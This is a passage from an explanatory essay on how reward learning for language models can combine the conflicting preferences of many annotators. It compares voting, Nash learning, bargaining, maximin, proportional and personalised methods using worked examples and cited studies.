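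The paper also proves that strategyproofness can greatly reduce utility. The proof turns reward learning into a voting problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either always follow the same annotator, even if everyone else wants the opposite, or always choose between the same two responses, even if both are nearly worthless to everyone. In the worst case, average utility with k annotators is therefore at most 1/k of the best available, or 1 per cent for a hundred annotators. This ratio, like other ratios of utility, depends on where zero is, but the paper also proves that the loss stays large when measured as a difference.

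To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the language model can vary each feature of its responses independently, within limits. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate separately how much each annotator values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' values.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

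The median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the only feature is how much a response resembles A rather than B. Ana's value is 3, and Ben's and Chloe's are both −1, so the median is −1. It stays at −1 even if Ben reports −2 or −1,000. Because the estimates are imperfect, annotators may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each makes.

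But the median also ignores Ana's honest 3, so B wins here, as it would in a vote, however much A matters to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the highest average utility as annotators and comparisons increase, but the proof relies on the median approaching the average, which can fail when a minority cares much more than everyone else. In the college example, mentioning the Pell Grant raises average utility but leaves the median user worse off, and asking more people doesn't change that.

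Payments can discourage lying while still allowing strengths to be added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for whatever her report costs everyone else. Suppose the strengths are in dollars. If everyone is honest, A wins, and Ana pays $2 because Ben and Chloe would otherwise have got B. She still comes out ahead by $1. If Ben claims that B is worth $2.50 to him, B wins, but he has to pay the $2 that Ana and Chloe lose between them for a gain worth only $1 to him, so he does better by telling the truth.

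However, this brings back the problem that a dollar matters less to some people than to others, and Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes changing workers' influence over time so that honest feedback earns them more influence or pay in the long run. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, which tries to identify the most accurate annotator and give her more weight. That works when annotators estimate the same thing, such as whether a proof is correct. But if Ana and Ben want different things, both can report their preferences with perfect accuracy, so accuracy gives the developer no reason to favour either.

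## What can be done without adding strengths across people?

A developer who can't find a common unit for strengths of preference, or who has one but rejects adding them, still has to train a model. The alternatives need different amounts of information about how one person's strengths of preference compare with another's. In the table, response A gives Ana a utility of 3 and Ben and Chloe 0 each, while response B gives Ana 0 and Ben and Chloe 1 each.

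| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Result for Ana, Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | B |
| Nash learning | Nothing | B every time |
| Proportional policy | Nothing | A a third of the time, otherwise B |
| Separate models | Nothing | A for Ana, B for Ben and Chloe |
| Product of gains | Nothing, but it needs a fallback | Depends on the fallback |
| Sum of strengths | Units | A |
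| Priority to the worst off | Levels | A tie, which the second-worst-off person breaks in favour of B |
| Adjustable average | Levels and units | A or B, depending on a parameter |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that several of these methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of the work is still in preprint.

### Counting heads

A vote uses only people's rankings, so it doesn't require comparing their scales. A preferentialist will object that a vote also leaves out how strongly Ana prefers A.

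With three or more responses, a majority-based rule usually looks for a *Condorcet winner*, which is a response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Sometimes there isn't one. The ten annotators whose votes went round in a circle earlier had these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four annotators | C | B | A |
| Three annotators | A | C | B |
| Three annotators | B | A | C |

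Annotators' combined preferences can form a cycle in which C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. Any such result depends on how preferences vary, and annotators who mostly agree should produce fewer cycles.

One response to a cycle is to choose at random. Let M(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, minus the share who prefer z to y. A *maximal lottery* gives each response y a probability p(y) such that

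Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z.

A response drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any rival on average. For the ten annotators, the lottery gives A and C 40 per cent each and B 20 per cent. Against B, C wins by 0.4 and A loses by 0.4. The lottery draws A and C equally often, so its average margin against B is zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability.

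Moving a response up someone's ranking can make the lottery less likely to choose it. Suppose one of the four annotators who rank A last moves it up to second place. A's probability rises to 50 per cent. If she then moves A to the top, its probability falls back to 40 per cent, because A now beats C by more, which raises the probability of B, and B beats A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this as a failure of *monotonicity*, the requirement that ranking a response higher never makes it less likely.

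*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to whole language models:

1. Developers train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It doesn't give each response its own score, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Two versions of the language model answer the same prompt, and the preference model estimates which of them wins.
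3. Training looks for the *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives its responses, that does best against its toughest opponent.

In symbols, the third step looks for

π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The game is symmetrical, so no other policy beats the solution more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate it by training the model against versions of itself, with a penalty on both players for drifting from the original model.

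Nash learning does not have to represent a cycle of preferences with a single score for each response, but it still learns from pooled choices. When all three annotators had the same choice noise, they picked A in 49.7 per cent of comparisons. Without a penalty for drift, both Nash learning and ordinary pooled training would therefore produce B every time. Kim and colleagues use a near-tie like this to criticise both methods, because almost half the annotators never get the response they prefer, and a tiny change in the data can reverse which response the model always gives.

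*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained by Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of comparisons on a summarisation task against the same model trained by RLHF. It adds that Nash learning is harder to optimise, because it must search for the best opponent as well as the best policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a newer version that deliberately explores responses it knows less about beat both RLHF and earlier Nash methods with the same amount of computation. These results show that Nash learning is good at winning comparisons. But a win rate counts votes, so a preferentialist can't use it to judge whether the winning responses satisfied more preference overall.

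Nash learning achieves the smallest possible worst-case distortion. Halpern and colleagues report that this guarantee still holds when training penalizes drift, if we compare the policy only with others that have drifted no further. So someone who thinks strengths of preference should be added across people, but can observe only choices, has a reason to use Nash learning even though it never calculates the sum.

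### Gains over a fallback

The mathematician John Nash also proposed a rule for bargaining that uses the sizes of people's preferences without a common unit. It needs a *fallback*, d, which is what everyone gets if they can't agree. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, the rule selects the one with the largest product of gains:

Π<sub>i</sub> [u<sub>i</sub>(x) − u<sub>i</sub>(d)].

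Subtracting the value each person gives the fallback removes the effect of where that person's zero is set. Halving Ana's numbers halves the product for every option, so the options stay in the same order. Arrow's theorem does not apply because the rule uses a third option, the fallback, to measure preferences between the other two.

The choice of fallback can settle the result. Suppose that it gives Ben and Chloe a utility of −1 each:

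| Ana's utility for the fallback | Product for A | Product for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 × 1 × 1 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 | A |
| −1 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | Tie |
| −2 | 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | B |

Ana prefers A to B by 3 in every row, but she does worse the more she dislikes the fallback. That makes sense in a negotiation, where someone who has more to lose by walking away has to accept less. It is harder to justify in reward learning, where annotators don't negotiate and the fallback could be a refusal, the original model's answer or no product at all.

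*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a version that measures each person's gain from her own worst option. If A and B are the only options, both products are zero, because each option is somebody's worst. A developer could still randomise between them. If the model gives A with probability q, the product is 3q × (1 − q) × (1 − q), which is largest when q is one third. Ana's 3 multiplies the product for every q, so it doesn't change which q is best, and A would get the same probability if her preference were as weak as Ben's.

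The product also tends to favour compromise. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but with two people and a fallback utility of zero, the products are 4 and 3. The second product is lower because switching to that response halves one person's gain and raises the other's by only half. This isn't concern for equality, since the rule has no information about who is better off.

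A developer also needs more data to apply the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't identify the response with the larger product. If the labels split evenly between two responses, the annotators might all be indifferent, or they might form two camps with strong and opposite preferences. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on features of the responses.

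*GTAlign* (2025) compared a product with a sum in training, but the two parties were a user and the language model, not a group of annotators. The product did best of four reward designs on the paper's own measure of joint welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2 per cent. This suggests that a product is practical as a training reward, but provides little evidence about conflicts between people.

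### The worst-off annotator

A developer could also choose whichever response is best for the person who ends up worst off. This *maximin* rule doesn't use the sizes of gains, but it still relies on a comparison between people. It needs level comparability, because the developer has to judge whether Ana is worse off with B than Ben is with A.

With the original numbers, the lowest utility is 0 under both responses. If the rule breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, B wins, because that person has 1 under B and 0 under A. If we add 2 to all of Ben's and Chloe's utilities, the lowest utility becomes 2 under A and stays 0 under B, so A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change which response has the higher sum.

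*MaxMin-RLHF*, a method from 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators and updates the language model using the reward of whichever group is doing worst. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't identify that group by itself, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change the model's predictions. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's scores.

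Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, avoid this problem by using a reward with the same endpoints for everyone. Their language models predicted how different groups answer survey questions, and each group's reward ran from 0 to 1 according to how closely the prediction matched that group's answers. The rewards are therefore comparable as measures of accuracy, but a mismatch may still matter more to some groups than to others.

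They compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards, which were the average, the lowest, and their own method, which gives every group some weight but more to groups with low past scores. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. If the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method takes a plain average. They used three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and two collections of surveys, one covering different countries and the other demographic groups in the United States.

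The adaptive method raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging. Training on the lowest reward was less successful. When the models predicted the spread of answers in the international surveys, it scored lower than the adaptive method both on average and for the worst-off group, whose score it is meant to raise. Srewa and colleagues suggest that a model learns less when each update uses only one group's reward. On one task with the US surveys, training on the lowest reward scored slightly higher than the adaptive method for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but much lower on average (0.434 against 0.499). With the smallest model, it also had a higher average than the adaptive method on another task.

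They also trained models on the most common answer to each question across all groups, which is similar to training on majority labels in ordinary reward learning. This lowered the Gemma model's average score for ranking answers in the international surveys from 0.461 to 0.339, while the adaptive method reached 0.511. However, all the scores measure agreement with another model's predictions of what each group would say, and the questions were multiple choice. The results are some evidence that the choice of rule matters in practice, but not that any of these rules satisfies people's preferences better in ordinary conversations.

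### Between the minimum and the average

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that includes both maximin and the average. If r<sub>i</sub> is a response's reward for person i, and there are N people, its combined reward is

(1/α) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(αr<sub>i</sub>)],

or the ordinary average when α is 0. As α becomes more negative, the worst-off person has more influence, and in the limit the formula gives the lowest reward. As α becomes more positive, it approaches the highest.

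| α | Combined reward for A | Combined reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Plus infinity | 3 | 1 |

B wins if α is below about −0.48, and A wins if it is above that. The developer can choose how much priority to give the worst off, but has to know more about people than the sum requires. Adding the same constant to everybody's rewards doesn't change the result, but adding a constant only to Ben's can. Changing everyone's unit together can also reverse the result. If α is −0.6, B wins, but if we halve everybody's rewards and keep the same α, A wins. So we can't interpret a value of α until we know how large a reward of 1 is.

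Their other proposal is to ask each annotator for a probability for each response, showing how much she likes it, instead of a single choice. If P<sub>i</sub>(y) is person i's probability for response y, the pooled probability is proportional to

[Σ P<sub>i</sub>(y)<sup>α</sup>]<sup>1/α</sup>,

or to the geometric mean of the probabilities when α is 0. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe report the probabilities with which they chose A earlier, 0.953, 0.269 and 0.269. With α at 1, the rule takes their ordinary average, which is what pooled Bradley–Terry training fits, and B wins with 50.3 per cent. With α at 0, A wins with 58.3 per cent.

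The geometric mean gives the preferentialist's answer because it adds strengths of preference in another form. The logarithm of each person's odds is her strength of preference divided by her choice noise, and taking a geometric mean of probabilities averages these logarithms. Using it therefore means assuming that choice noise, or whatever determines the reported probabilities, is a common unit. Park and colleagues show that pooling probabilities and combining rewards can also give the same result more generally, under an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options. Unless α is 0, though, this depends on where each person's zero is set.

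### A model for each person

If Ana can have A while Ben and Chloe have B, there is no conflict to settle. The main obstacle is that most people supply too few comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Park and colleagues deal with this by splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part. All the annotators' data go towards learning a set of features, ψ(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Each person then has a short list of weights, θ<sub>i</sub>, and her reward is

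r<sub>i</sub>(x, y) = θ<sub>i</sub> · ψ(x, y).

A person's own comparisons have to determine only her weights. Another version sorts people into clusters and gives each person the weights of the cluster that best predicts her choices. Using more clusters fits individuals better but leaves less data for each cluster.

Park and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five workers who had labelled the most pairs. Each worker supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the personal and clustered reward models predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a pooled one. This held when training could adjust the shared features, but personal weights on top of fixed features did less well. These workers are an easy case, because an ordinary user may never label thousands of pairs.

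Developers can also keep several reward models without knowing who belongs to which group. Halpern and colleagues describe a small ensemble of models that together reproduce the share of people who prefer each response. The developer might then show a user several answers, pick the model that fits what she says she wants, or sample from the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues also repeat a warning that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

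### Reproducing the spread of opinion

A single model that samples its responses could also aim to give each one in proportion to how many people rank it first. The simplest way is to pick an annotator at random and give her favourite response. Response A would then come up a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues show that a developer who sees only pooled comparisons can't always work out what share of people rank each response first, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. But the win rates do put an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks response A first also prefers A to every other response, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate against any of them. Their method calculates this limit for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to it.

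For the ten annotators in the cycle, the limits are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Because these add up to 1, each limit equals the share of annotators who rank that response first. The maximal lottery gave A 40 per cent and B 20 per cent, although three annotators rank A first and three rank B first.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often each method's choices beat a film picked at random, and compared each film's probability with the share of people who ranked it first. The last column gives this ratio for the film that did worst:

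| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of probability to share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional method | 0.599 | 0.487 |

The proportional method gave every film at least about half its share, while the other two gave some films nothing. Pooled training has an advantage in the middle column because it maximises Borda count, which is a film's win rate against random rivals. The proportional method has a setting that shifts probability towards responses with higher limits. At the extreme of this setting, the win rate rises to 0.778 and the lowest ratio falls to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every favourite a share and always select a Condorcet winner when there is one.

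They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model and compared it with one trained by DPO. When a thousand simulated people compared colours, the proportional model's win rate against the original model was 0.616, compared with 0.857 for DPO, but its lowest ratio was 0.088, compared with zero for DPO. On a large set of ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the responses on behalf of groups that wanted different styles. The proportional model's win rate was 0.840 and its lowest ratio 0.501, compared with 0.848 and 0.379 for DPO. It was more proportional on these prompts with only a slightly lower win rate, but the groups were simulated, and GPT-4.1 also sorted the model's responses into groups.

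For a preferentialist, proportionality has the same defect as a vote, because it counts favourites and ignores how strongly people prefer them. It also seems wrong for some questions. If a tenth of annotators prefer an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a model shouldn't recommend that dose to one user in ten. The method suits tasks such as suggesting a film or a poem, where a variety of answers is valuable in itself.

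### When everyone gets the same answer

Separate models for each person work best when each response affects only the person who asked for it. If a user wants help harassing her neighbour, a model fitted to her preferences would help her, even though the neighbour never labelled anything. A city that uses a model to write a single public notice can't give Ana and Ben different versions. Before a new user has expressed any preferences, the developer has to choose a default for her.

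Personalisation also requires the developer to make some decisions for everybody, such as how many clusters to maintain and which requests the model should refuse no matter who asks. People will disagree about these decisions too, and fitting more personal weights can't settle that disagreement, because the dispute is over what the weights may control.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even for a system with one user. They think that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that a single utility scale can't represent values that can't be ranked against each other. On their view, an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree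 on the standards.

We already apply standards to many human roles without measuring how strongly people want things. A good tutor, for example, doesn't hand over the answers the night before an exam, however badly the student wants them. A standard can also rule out some preferences altogether, such as the neighbours' wish to stop Dana practising her religion. If everyone has to agree on a standard, each person only needs to compare it with what would happen without it, so their preferences don't need a common unit.

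But people may disagree about the standard. *Constitutional AI* trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list itself comes from combining people's preferences about principles. Somebody also has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. One possible standard for the college chatbot requires it to mention the Pell Grant. If the students vote on the standard, the high-income majority can reject it. If they bargain, the low-income students may have to give way because they have more to lose from having no chatbot. We would naturally justify including the grant by saying that it matters more to the students who need it, which is a comparison between people.

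A defender of agreed standards can accept this and still deny that anyone has to add up preferences. The claim of a student who can't afford college without the grant rests on her need, which others can recognise without knowing how strongly she feels. Weighing such claims is less exact than adding up preferences, and people will sometimes disagree about which claim is stronger. But they can argue openly about a few standards, whereas training a reward model settles thousands of conflicts between annotators without anyone having to give a reason.
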